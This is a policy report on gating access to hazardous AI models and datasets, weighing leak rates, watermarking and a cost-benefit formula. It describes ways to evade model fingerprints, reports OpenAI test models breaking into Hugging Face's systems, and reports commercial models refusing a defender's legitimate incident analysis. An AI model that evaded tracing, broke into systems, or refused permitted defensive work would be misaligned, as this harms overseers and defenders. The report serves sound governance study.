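In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the companies announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they said the public faced no immediate threat. They withheld knowledge rather than a model, by not naming the affected algorithms or publishing their methods.

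Defenders can already use this delay to switch to the newer US post-quantum standards, which mathematicians designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027. Every organization that switches lowers u in the formula.

The delay may be short, though. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and the announcement told everyone that there is something to find. The delay also can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded. If one of the weaknesses eventually makes those messages readable, they will be exposed even if the sender has since switched to a new standard. Most of the value of withholding the methods depends on whether other organizations move faster because of the statement, and it is too early to say whether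 they will.

### Cracked games and methamphetamine

Researchers have measured the effects of temporary barriers more precisely outside AI. In *The revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, Volckmann (2024) studied 86 games protected by Denuvo, software that stops people from running pirated copies. Pirates often crack it eventually, after a length of time that varied by game. A crack in the first week cost the publisher about 20% of the game's revenue, while one after 12 weeks cost almost nothing. Publishers rarely reveal sales, so Volckmann estimated them from public data on the game store Steam.

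This is good evidence that a leaky barrier can provide nearly all of its benefit before it fails. Denuvo works because most people who will pay full price for a game do so soon after release, so little revenue is left to lose when the crack appears. Few hazardous artifacts lose their value to misusers that quickly. A list of unrepaired security holes might, if companies fix them within weeks, but instructions for making a dangerous virus would be about as harmful in the thirteenth week as in the first.

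A crackdown on drug ingredients is closer to a case where demand lasts. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied what happened after US authorities shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, and admissions for drug treatment by 35%. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions nearly returned to theirs within 18 months.

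The crackdown still prevented some harm. If hospital admissions rose steadily back to normal over the 18 months, the total reduction equals about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Users didn't make up for the missed admissions afterwards. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, which people also associated with the drug.

New suppliers of the ingredients limited how long the shortage could last, as an open-weight rival limits the delay from a gate on a model. The comparison is too favorable to AI gates in one respect. Drug makers need fresh chemicals for every batch, so the authorities can cause another shortage by closing another supplier. A leak of model weights is permanent, so a gate on them has only one chance to cause delay. The drug study is a better guide to controls on things that misusers must keep buying, such as computing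 time or laboratory supplies.

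## Norms, records and the burden on honest users

Most people who meet an access gate don't intend to misuse anything. They read the terms, fill in the form and mostly keep their word, so a gate changes their behavior more reliably than a criminal's. This can stop honest people from unknowingly spreading hazardous material, but it can also do harm by keeping them from material they need for beneficial work.

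### What a hazard label can do

Honest people do much of the spreading when a model or dataset leaks. The programmers who shrank LLaMA, wrote software for it and published instructions were mostly enthusiasts, and they had little reason to see Meta's gate as more than a licensing matter. Friction lasts longer if people like them leave a leaked model or dataset alone, but they will do that only if somebody tells them it is dangerous.

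Users can't tell from a bare request form that a model is hazardous. Most gates exist for licensing, and the form for a model that could help design a virus may look just like the form for Llama. So the gatekeeper has to state the hazard. Peng and colleagues concluded from the withdrawn face datasets that taking a dataset down without saying why has little influence on later users.

### GPT-4chan and Hugging Face's first rules

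Hugging Face explained its decision in 2022 when it disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model that Yannic Kilcher had trained on hateful message-board posts. It had first considered milder limits. Kilcher had already let the model post more than 30,000 messages on the same board. As Gorwa and Veale recount, much of the argument took place on the model's public discussion page, where Kilcher could defend the project. Staff removed the download but left the page up, so later visitors could read the objections.

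Hugging Face had no policy for such a case at the time. It published one that August, though for models it only asked users for feedback and set out no principles. In 2023 it replaced that policy with a list of content it could restrict, and said it would consider how people had used a model as well as what its maker intended. Gorwa and Veale link the first policy to the GPT-4chan controversy, so the episode probably helped create rules.

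It is harder to show that users adopted the norm. One anonymous user objected at the time that "a model is a tool". Three years later, the volunteers who hid Civitai's banned models on Hugging Face under generic names evidently knew the rule and expected it to be enforced, but they didn't agree with the rule.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known plan to restrict hazardous research to approved readers failed before it took effect. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of the patients with confirmed infections had died. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

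In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions of the H5N1 papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government would find a way to give the full versions to scientists and health officials who needed them. Somebody then had to decide who qualified, including in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry, and stop those readers from passing the details on. US export-control and freedom-of-information laws made selective sharing even harder.

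In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva. Most of the group concluded that nobody could set up a workable system for restricting access soon enough, and preferred full publication after a delay. At the end of March the American panel reviewed revised papers, reversed its position and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months. Restricting access might have achieved little anyway, since Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta.

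The dispute still changed what scientists did. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, and the pause lasted about a year. In March, the US government told its agencies to review the research they fund on the most dangerous pathogens for possible misuse. These norms concerned which experiments to do and fund, and did little to restrict who could read the results. Flu laboratories had reason to follow them because they depend on grants and on their reputation in a small field, unlike someone who downloads models under a pseudonym.

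An AI developer has one advantage over the journals because it can keep a model on its own servers and let approved people use it there, whereas every approved reader of the H5N1 papers would have had a copy. The developer still has to decide who qualifies in other countries.

### Records and takedowns

A gate that requires names gives the gatekeeper a list of people who have the artifact. The gatekeeper can warn them if somebody discovers a new danger, and an investigator can start with them after a leak. The list is much less useful if nobody verifies the details. A thief could also use a list of everyone who holds a hazardous dataset to pick the holder with the worst security.

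Terms that users accept also give the owner grounds for asking websites to remove copies. Gorwa and Veale point out that licenses work well with existing copyright takedown rules. The website only has to judge whether somebody had permission to post a model, not how dangerous the model is. But if the license restricts what people do with the model, the website has to decide whether somebody has broken a condition that may be vague.

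People can also use vague license conditions to get satire removed. Hugging Face took down satirical models that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing, on the basis of a loosely written license for the voice-conversion software behind them. Gorwa and Veale describe this use of licenses as politically motivated. Owners like license takedowns because they don't have to prove harm, and a government can use them against satire for the same reason.

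The terms often get lost when somebody copies or retrains a model, so *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) urged Hugging Face to make uploaders of such versions keep the original gate, and to check automatically for models that closely resemble gated ones. The paper also suggested that sites could slightly alter the weights of every downloaded copy to make leaks traceable to their source.

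### Marking each copy

If a developer gives each recipient a slightly different file, it can tell whose copy leaked. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes an efficient way to do this for models that contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text.

1. The developer trains 64 small sets of changes to the model's weights, called adapters. There are four for each of 16 positions in a code. Each adapter makes the model pick unusual experts, but only when a prompt begins with a secret phrase for that position.
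2. The developer gives each recipient a different 16-digit code, in which every digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3.
3. To make a recipient's copy, the developer takes the 16 adapters that match the code and adds their numbers to the model's weights.
4. When a copy turns up somewhere, the developer enters the 16 secret phrases, records which experts the model uses, and looks up the resulting code.

The adapters took one to two hours to train on a single processor, and each new copy took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds to make. With 10,000 recipients, the method identified every unaltered copy in ten trials. The marked models kept about 97% of the originals' accuracy on four tests of mathematics, coding, facts and reading, although one lost almost five percentage points in mathematics. Sixteen digits allow more than four billion codes, which is enough for every recipient.

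A recipient can try to damage the mark. Compressing the weights to 4 bits, as llama.cpp did with LLaMA, did little to hide it from a developer who had the file. Deleting the least used half of the experts in the marked layers cut the share of copies that the fourth step identified among 10,000 recipients to between 12% and 73%, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues could still identify all of them by comparing the leaked weights with the original and the adapters, but this requires the leaked file, and the original must stay secret. If someone steals the unmarked original from the developer, there is no mark to trace.

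Recipients can also pool their copies and average the weights. Suppose four recipients have the two-digit codes 00, 11, 01 and 10. Averaging the first two copies gives an even mix of 0 and 1 at both positions, and so does averaging the last two, so the developer cannot tell which pair leaked. The chance of such a coincidence falls with code length and rises with the number of recipients. Liu and colleagues tested groups of various sizes up to 100, and the table gives the largest size at which they could name at least one member in every trial.

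| Adapters trained | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 3 | None |
| 64 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 128 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 192 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

For a hazardous model with a few hundred recipients, this is probably enough, because a leaker would have to recruit many others without anyone reporting the plan. Other schemes are weaker. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a few recipients can easily merge their copies into a model whose mark does not reliably match any of theirs. Its remedy is to make the merged model useless.

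Liu and colleagues also tested their own method, and marks often do worse when others attack them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes for proving who owns a model. They evaded nine at least 94% of the time and the tenth 65% of the time. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) had introduced one of the nine in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, where they proposed giving each recipient's copy different marks. They had also warned that a mark may be useless after one check, because whoever runs the suspect model sees the secret prompt and can block it.

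These attacks assume that the suspect runs the model on a private server and the developer can only send it questions. If the model is on BitTorrent, as LLaMA was, the developer can download it and test it in private. Marks should therefore work better against public leaks than against a company that quietly uses a model without permission. Datasets are harder to protect. Marks in image collections survive ordinary processing but not deliberate removal, according to *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025).

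Tracing a leak achieves little unless somebody acts on the result. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer and said that the copy carried a watermark. The watermark may have identified the customer, but Mistral had given the model to only a few selected customers and might have identified the source without it. Mensch's mild wording doesn't suggest that he was keen to punish the customer. A developer may be even less able to act against a recipient abroad. A watermark also shows only whose copy leaked, not whether the recipient leaked it or someone stole it.

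The threat of tracing could still make recipients more careful, which would lower the leak rate. That helps most where a gate already lasts a long time, since halving the leak rate of a gate that lasts a week adds only a week.

### Researchers who wait or get refused

Gates also take up honest applicants' time. A short wait, like the one for Llama 2, matters little to most people. A refusal matters more, and reviewers probably wrongly refuse some kinds of applicants more often than others. An applicant from a famous university is easier to check than one from an unknown college, and Meta's original LLaMA program was for people at institutions, which left out anyone who worked alone. Nobody seems to have published how many honest applicants such gates turn away.

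Gates also make results harder to check. Anyone who wants to recheck how the models in Bahuguna's study reached their answers, for example, must first apply for the saved reasoning. That is a reasonable requirement because it keeps the questions out of training data. Hosted models are a bigger problem because their developers can change or withdraw them. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone partway through a study of it had to stop. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported its return on July 1, nineteen days after the government's order.

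Some of the people who most needed the restricted H5N1 details were outside the countries arguing about them. Fouchier's team had started from a virus found in Indonesia. Health officials there could have used a list of the dangerous mutations to check local poultry samples, but under the redaction plan they would have had to ask a foreign government for it.

### Hugging Face's attack logs

Defenders can lose access to AI models when they most need it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which required submitting the attackers' real commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the commercial models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. *Hugging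 Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent none of the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack, but said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company's main business is sharing open-weight models, so this advice also suits its interests.

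Anthropic's gate let Hugging Face use both models, but the company ran into trouble with safeguards that judged each request by its content. Checking the user could have solved this. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that a provider could accept verified evidence that the logs came from the company's own systems and then make a narrow exception. OpenMined, a nonprofit, is promoting its own technology for this, but the idea doesn't depend on that technology. A provider could also approve security teams in advance, which would work better than verifying them during an attack.

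The refusals did less harm to defenders because GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was available. They also gave less protection, since an attacker could have used the same model. A gate can do the most good when no open equivalent exists, but that is also when the honest people it excludes lose the most.

### Europe's lost access to Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to halt foreign access to its most advanced models but gave no details of its security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some of the roughly 200 organizations with Mythos Preview kept access, including the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

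Constantin attributes the difference to how the export rule worked rather than to merit. An agency that helps protect 27 countries seems at least as good a candidate for defensive access as a single company. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that Washington first let Anthropic restore Mythos to some "trusted" US firms. Washington lifted the controls on July 1. If ENISA regained access then, it lost 19 days of access during the roughly 20 weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the open release of GLM-5.3.

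In the longer term, gates may erode trust. Governments and companies that have seen a foreign supplier cut off access overnight have a reason to prefer models they can run themselves. OpenMined cites reports that the US government's power over hosted models is pushing some developers toward open weights, because nobody can switch those off. If that continues, heavy-handed use of gates will make ungated equivalents appear sooner.

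### Drawing attention to the danger

Another objection is that restricting something makes people think it is worth having. The American panel's request turned two unpublished flu papers into world news. When an artist complained on Civitai about a model that imitated the artist's style, staff replied that the complaint had led many more users to make similar models, then announced a contest for the best one. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, a user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. Gorwa and Veale report both Civitai incidents.

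Defenders of gates can answer that learning that something is dangerous is very different from having it. Few people who read about the flu papers could have made the virus, even with the full text. Publicity does more damage when the material is easy to use and already in circulation, as it was on Civitai. A gatekeeper can also restrict a broad category, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data, so that the restriction doesn't reveal which item is most dangerous.

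The advice to give reasons for a restriction conflicts to some extent with the need to withhold dangerous details. A label that says "could help someone make a virus more contagious" tells an honest researcher enough to leave a dataset alone, while one that lists the relevant mutations would help a misuser. A gatekeeper can usually say what kind of harm it fears without explaining how to cause it, but when a discovery is surprising, revealing that it is possible may give away most of the secret.

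### False assurance

A gate can also do harm by making a developer feel safe enough to skip a better safeguard, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Suppose that a release with no protection would do 100 units of harm, that the better safeguard prevents 50% of it, and that a gate prevents 30% of whatever harm is left. The gate alone would leave 70 units of harm, the better safeguard alone would leave 50, and both together would leave 35.

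| Protection | Remaining harm |
|---|---|
| Gate only | 70 |
| Safeguard only | 50 |
| Both | 35 |

Adding a gate to the safeguard cuts the harm from 50 to 35, but replacing the safeguard with a gate raises it to 70. If d is the chance that the gate displaces the safeguard, the expected harm with a gate is 35 + 35d. In this example, the gate does more harm than good only if that exceeds 50, which happens when d is more than about 43%, so a developer would have to be quite easily lulled into dropping the safeguard. A weaker gate or a stronger safeguard would lower the threshold.

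Nobody has measured d for AI developers, but some cases suggest it is often low. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 despite the gate on Mythos, and Hugging Face's staff didn't trust a gate to contain GPT-4chan. However, the forum group's two weeks with Mythos Preview suggest that a company can announce a strict gate and still watch it poorly.

Gating access may also lead a developer to release something it would otherwise have kept to itself. Without the option of a researchers-only program, Meta might never have released LLaMA, and there would have been nothing to leak. Or it might have released LLaMA openly, as it later did with Llama 2. Before a release, developers can ask whether they would still go ahead if they knew the file would be public in a week. If they wouldn't, they should offer access only through their own servers, or not at all.

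## At what leak rate a gate is worth having

If a developer expects a leak within weeks, whether a gate is still worth setting up depends on how much harm it would prevent, what it would cost, and how soon an equivalent model or dataset will appear elsewhere. The formula below combines these factors. It is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

### The formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
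|---|---|---|
| h | Yearly harm if the artifact were open, beyond what people would do with other tools | 100 |
| c | Yearly cost of the gate, mostly to honest users who wait or get refused | 20 |
| F | One-time cost of setting the gate up | 5 |
| L | Leak rate per year | Varies |
| R | Rate of independent availability per year | 2 |
| f | Residual friction, the share of harm the gate still prevents after a leak | 0 to 0.4 |

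Harm and costs need a common unit, such as millions of dollars. An R of 2 means a rival publishes equivalent material after six months on average. The formula assumes that leaks and rival releases happen randomly and independently, each at a constant rate.

The gate works fully until the first leak or rival release. The chance that neither has happened by time t is exp(−Lt) × exp(−Rt) = exp(−(L + R)t), so the gate works fully for 1/(L + R) years on average. During that time it prevents h and costs c per year, for an average net benefit of (h − c)/(L + R).

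If the rival's release comes first, the gate has nothing left to protect and the developer drops it. The leak comes first with probability L/(L + R). Leaked copies are then the only source outside the gate until a rival publishes, which takes another 1/R years on average. Each year of this second period prevents f·h and still costs c. Adding the two periods and subtracting the set-up cost gives:

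value of the gate = (h − c)/(L + R) + (f·h − c) × L/(R(L + R)) − F

The middle term counts only if f·h is greater than c. Otherwise the developer abandons the gate as soon as it leaks.

### Setting up a gate and keeping one

Deciding whether to drop a gate because it has leaked is different from deciding whether to set one up. The developer has already spent F and cannot undo the leak, so keeping the gate is worthwhile only if f·h is greater than c, whether the leak took a week or a year. In the example, f must be above 0.2.

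The leak rate does matter before the developer sets up the gate. If there is no residual friction, the value is above zero only when:

L < (h − c)/F − R

With the example's numbers, the break-even leak rate is 80/5 − 2, or 14 a year, which means a leak after 26 days on average. This rate depends heavily on the set-up cost, F. With F at 1, the gate is worth having even if it leaks after five days on average. With F at 20, it has to last six months on average. A request form on Hugging Face takes an uploader very little effort to switch on, so it can be worth having for a few days' protection, while a program that vets every partner has to last much longer before it leaks.

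The break-even leak rate also depends on how quickly the developer notices a leak. The forum group used Mythos Preview for two weeks before Bloomberg's story appeared. If a developer takes a month to notice, and the leaked gate prevents nothing in that time, honest users put up with the gate for a month without benefit. The break-even rate then falls from 14 leaks a year to about 11.

### Worked numbers

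The table gives the value of the gate in the example for different leak rates and levels of residual friction.

| Leak rate | Average time to a leak | Value with f = 0 | Value with f = 0.25 | Value with f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 a year | 4 years | 30.6 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| 1 a year | 1 year | 21.7 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| 4 a year | 3 months | 8.3 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 14 a year | 26 days | 0 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
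| 52 a year | 1 week | −3.5 | −1.1 | 6.1 |

Friction hardly matters for a gate that lasts for years, but it determines whether a gate that leaks in a week is worth setting up. Once f reaches 0.3, a gate is worth setting up at any leak rate, because its benefit after the leak is enough to justify setting it up.

In the example of 10,000 would-be misusers, f is about 0.4 if 700 of the 1,000 determined ones lack technical skill and each determined misuser does 100 times as much harm as a casual one. If everyone has the skill, f is about 0.09. If 700 lack it but AI agents cut the time needed by 90% for everyone, including casual misusers and skilled people, f is about 0.04. The last two values are below 0.2, so the developer should drop the gate once it leaks, and the column for f = 0 applies. Capable agents could therefore turn a gate worth having at any leak rate into one worth having only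 if it holds for at least 26 days.

### When the harm is only postponed

The table counts as prevented all the harm misusers would have done while waiting. If three-quarters of it is only delayed, h should be 25 instead of 100. A gate that never leaked would then be worth 5 a year after annual costs, for an average of six months, or 2.5 in total. That is less than the set-up cost of 5, so the gate isn't worth having at any leak rate. Friction doesn't change this, because a leaky gate with friction prevents no more harm than one that never leaks.

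In this example, a gate must prevent at least 30% of the harm to be worth having. In the earlier calculation, a five-month delay prevented about 49% of the harm if defenders halved the possible damage every six months, and about 10% if they did nothing. At 49%, the break-even leak rate is 3.8 a year, or about three months to a leak. The true break-even rate is lower, because a three-month delay would prevent less harm than a five-month one. At 10%, the prevented harm doesn't cover the gate's yearly cost. So whether the gate is worth setting up can depend on defenders' work, which the developer doesn't control.

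### Where the assumptions fail

Rivals need time to catch up, so they don't publish at random at a constant rate. If the rival releases after exactly six months, the break-even leak rate rises from 14 to 16 a year, and a gate that leaks once a year on average is worth about 26 instead of 22. Assuming a constant rate therefore makes little difference to the results.

How soon rivals catch up matters more. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap with the leading ones. With one leak a year and no friction, the example's gate becomes worthless when rivals need about 24 days to publish an equivalent. The lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured gives an R of 1.7 to 3, making the gate worth 15 to 24. Uren's conclusion follows only for abilities that open models already have. R can also differ between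 abilities. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was much closer to the leading models at attacking a network than at exploiting Chrome.

A gate can also speed up the release of a substitute for what it protects. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile.

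Developers don't know their leak rate in advance, and valuing a gate at the average rate can mislead them. Suppose half of all gates like theirs leak after about a week and the other half last four years on average. The average leak rate is about 26 a year, and the formula with no friction gives a value of −2 at that rate. But the gates that leak quickly are worth −3.5 and the others 30.6, so a new gate is worth 13.5 on average. A developer who has seen several gates fail quickly may still be right to set one up, as long as some gates last.

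More dangerous artifacts may also leak more often (L may rise with h), because people try harder to get a famous hacking model than an obscure one. If the artifact behind the gate that leaks once a year would do ten times as much harm, the gate would be worth 322 at the same leak rate, but only 77 if the leak rate also rose tenfold. That is still more than the original 22, but if the leak rate rises in proportion to harm, the gate's value can never exceed 95, however dangerous the artifact is. L could instead fall as h rises, because people who hold something frightening may guard it better.

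For some artifacts, h stands for the risk of a single rare catastrophe. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a disaster that costs 100,000 gives the example's h of 100. Nobody knows such a chance precisely. At 1 in 10,000, h is 10 and the gate is never worth having. At 1 in 100, h is 1,000 and the gate is worth having even if it leaks after two days. A developer who finds all three chances equally likely should use the average h, which is 370 and gives a break-even leak rate of 68 a year, or about five days to a leak. Most of that average comes from the 1 in 100 case. For this kind of hazard, finding out how likely the disaster is helps more than arguing about whether a gate will last one month or two.

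### How many people to approve

Each person whom the developer approves may do useful work with the artifact and may also leak it. If each of N holders leaks at a rate of p a year, L is pN. Leaving friction aside, one more holder is worth approving if the yearly benefit from that person's work, b, satisfies:

b > p × (h − c)/(L + R)

The right side is the person's yearly chance of leaking multiplied by the value of the time the gate would have had left without the leak. At one leak a year, that value is about 27. If p is 0.05, as a one-week leak among 1,000 holders roughly suggests, a new holder must contribute about 1.3 a year. With Grimes's higher estimate, 2.45 in 10,000, the requirement is less than 0.01. A careless person with an even chance of leaking would have to contribute 13. So picking careful people matters more than keeping the list short.

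The rule can mislead developers who approve people one at a time. As the list grows, the gate is likely to leak sooner and has less value left to lose, so the loss from each new holder seems smaller. With 1,000 holders and a p of 0.05, the remaining value is only 1.5, and the loss from one more holder is less than 0.08. But the 980 people added to a list of 20 would have to contribute about 1,300 a year between them to make up for the faster leaks, which is 13 times the harm the gate prevents. A developer should choose the length of the list before the first approval, because once the list is long, every further approval will look harmless.

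The calculation undervalues long access lists if the work done by those with access stays useful after a leak. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos Preview before any public release. Those vulnerabilities stay fixed even if the model leaks. If most of the benefit lasts in this way, it can make sense to approve many partners for a short time and accept that the model will probably leak soon afterwards.

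Published fixes can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which studies Project Glasswing, cites earlier research that found more attacks in the short run after both disclosures and patches. The study therefore separates attacks that exploit a flaw before its disclosure from attacks that follow the disclosure. The partners' work should reduce the earlier attacks but may increase the later ones. The b in the rule is the reduction minus the increase, so it is smaller than a count of repaired holes suggests.

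Holders' motives affect p too. In a model by Kannan and Telang, a firm that trades in information about software flaws can profit by leaking it. If the firm is unregulated, society is almost always worse off than if a public-interest body collected reports and passed them on. Society does better if the firm can't leak or chooses not to. Developers have a similar reason to be wary of approving a company that could sell what it learns, even if its security is excellent.

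The law professor Peter Swire (2001) described the limit of long lists in a draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. He imagined Microsoft telling only its authorized representatives how to fix a flaw in its email program. Thousands or even millions of people might need to know, and hackers would soon hear of it too, so elaborate efforts to stop leaks could be expensive and achieve little. In the formula, this gate's N is so large that L exceeds any break-even rate.

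### Earlier models of disclosure

Swire developed the draft into a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes. The article starts from a contradiction between programmers, who say there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers, who say loose lips sink ships. Swire resolved it by asking separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

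| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

In the formula, help for attackers corresponds roughly to a higher h, and help that defenders lose because of the gate to a higher c. Both effects are large for AI models with hacking skills, which puts them in the information-sharing corner. That is why developers offer these models to chosen defenders.

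Swire's model has no leak rate, but it does account for secrets spreading. Secrecy works badly against people who can attack repeatedly and share what they learn, because a hidden trap that catches the first attacker fails once that attacker tells others. The 2001 draft adds that this knowledge often spreads slowly. The security experts Swire interviewed described novices who followed a step-by-step script and were stuck if step 23 failed, so some friction remains even where copying takes no effort.

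In *Swire on Disclosure*, the security specialist Adam Shostack (2004) praised Swire's article but noted that it ranks factors only as high or low. He also thought that estimating how much attackers learn from each attack is harder than Swire allowed, and warned that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire replied that such estimates are often hard to make. The same criticism applies to f. A developer who believes that f is 0.4 when it is really 0.1 will keep a leaked gate that costs 20 a year and prevents only 10.

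Shevlane and Dafoe applied this kind of analysis to AI research, asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, whether a good defense exists, and how hard that defense would be to spread. They expected publication to help defenders less in AI than in computer security, because software companies can send out a patch automatically, but there is no similar fix for people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They also identified a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use published research but couldn't have produced it themselves, and withholding affects these people most. A developer who considers only government hackers, who may be above the zone, will underestimate h.

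Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with the formula about what R should include. They think researchers should not justify publishing on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". On that view, R should include only the chance that misusers develop an equivalent themselves.

This can reverse the result. For the artifact with an h of 25, a gate is never worth having when R is 2. But if every developer withheld equivalent material, so that misusers had to develop it themselves and R fell to 0.25, the same gate would be worth having at any leak rate below 0.75 a year. Each developer acting alone would be right to release the artifact, even though it would be wrong for all of them to do so. A developer can calculate the gate's value both for acting alone and for acting together with its rivals,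 and if the answers differ, the next step is to talk to them. But if it can't influence them, it gains nothing by assuming that R is low.

Two models from July 2026 deal with AI releases directly. Landolt and colleagues treat a release as a game in which a laboratory chooses when attackers and defenders get a new model. Defenders need more steps than attackers because they must test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it. A simultaneous release therefore favors attackers, and the laboratory does best by giving defenders the model first. Landolt and colleagues estimated the two sides' abilities by polling a panel of language models, which is weak evidence for the size of the effect. They also assume that attackers stay a generation behind until the public release, which amounts to setting L at zero. A leak to attackers before then would close the gap that makes the defenders' head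 start valuable.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closest to the formula. It also uses constant rates and adds up all the ways of getting a substitute, including leaks, theft, resold access and rival releases. But it gives attackers and defenders separate rates, which matters because a gate delays defenders more than attackers if well-funded attackers find a substitute faster than small defenders do. In Commey's baseline, after a year without a release, about 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders have a substitute. The formula misses this effect because its single c counts a hospital's lost protection as an inconvenience.

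Commey also calculates the chance that a defender with early access finishes protecting its systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders work at the baseline speed, taking nearly five months on average, and get a five-month head start while attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, the chance is about 47%. With slow defenders and fast attackers, it can be about 11%, and even an unlimited head start would hardly raise it.

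Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of invented inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures aren't probabilities, and they depend on the range of inputs. Permanent control came out best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the range and 32.3% when Commey widened it. Commey also assumes very high residual friction among casual misusers, with misuse under permanent control staying at 4% of its level after an open release even if the weights have leaked. Nobody has measured how many attackers could act only with an easy public release. Commey lists this among six missing quantities, along with the time that sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute.

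## Which hazardous AI artifacts gain most from a gate

By the formula, a gate is worth most when the artifact leaks slowly, nobody else will produce an equivalent for years, and defenders prepare in the meantime. New laboratory data about dangerous viruses come closest to meeting all three conditions. Test datasets, model weights and hosted models each fall short on at least one, though the right kind of gate can still be worth having for each.

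### Biological training data

Anyone with enough computing power can train a chatbot on text from the web, but finding out how thousands of mutations change a virus means making the mutants and measuring them, which takes money, skill and a suitable laboratory. Because such data are hard to produce, Bloomfield and colleagues think that controlling them may reduce biological risk more than most other measures. They sort the data into five levels according to what an AI system could learn from them.

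| Level | What an AI system could learn | Who gets access | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern | Anyone | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users whose access somebody manages | Usage logs, download limits, alerts for odd behavior |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing copies |
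| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance | The same, plus facial recognition and records of where data came from |

Decoy records are fakes that an honest project would have no reason to open, so opening one alerts the people guarding the data.

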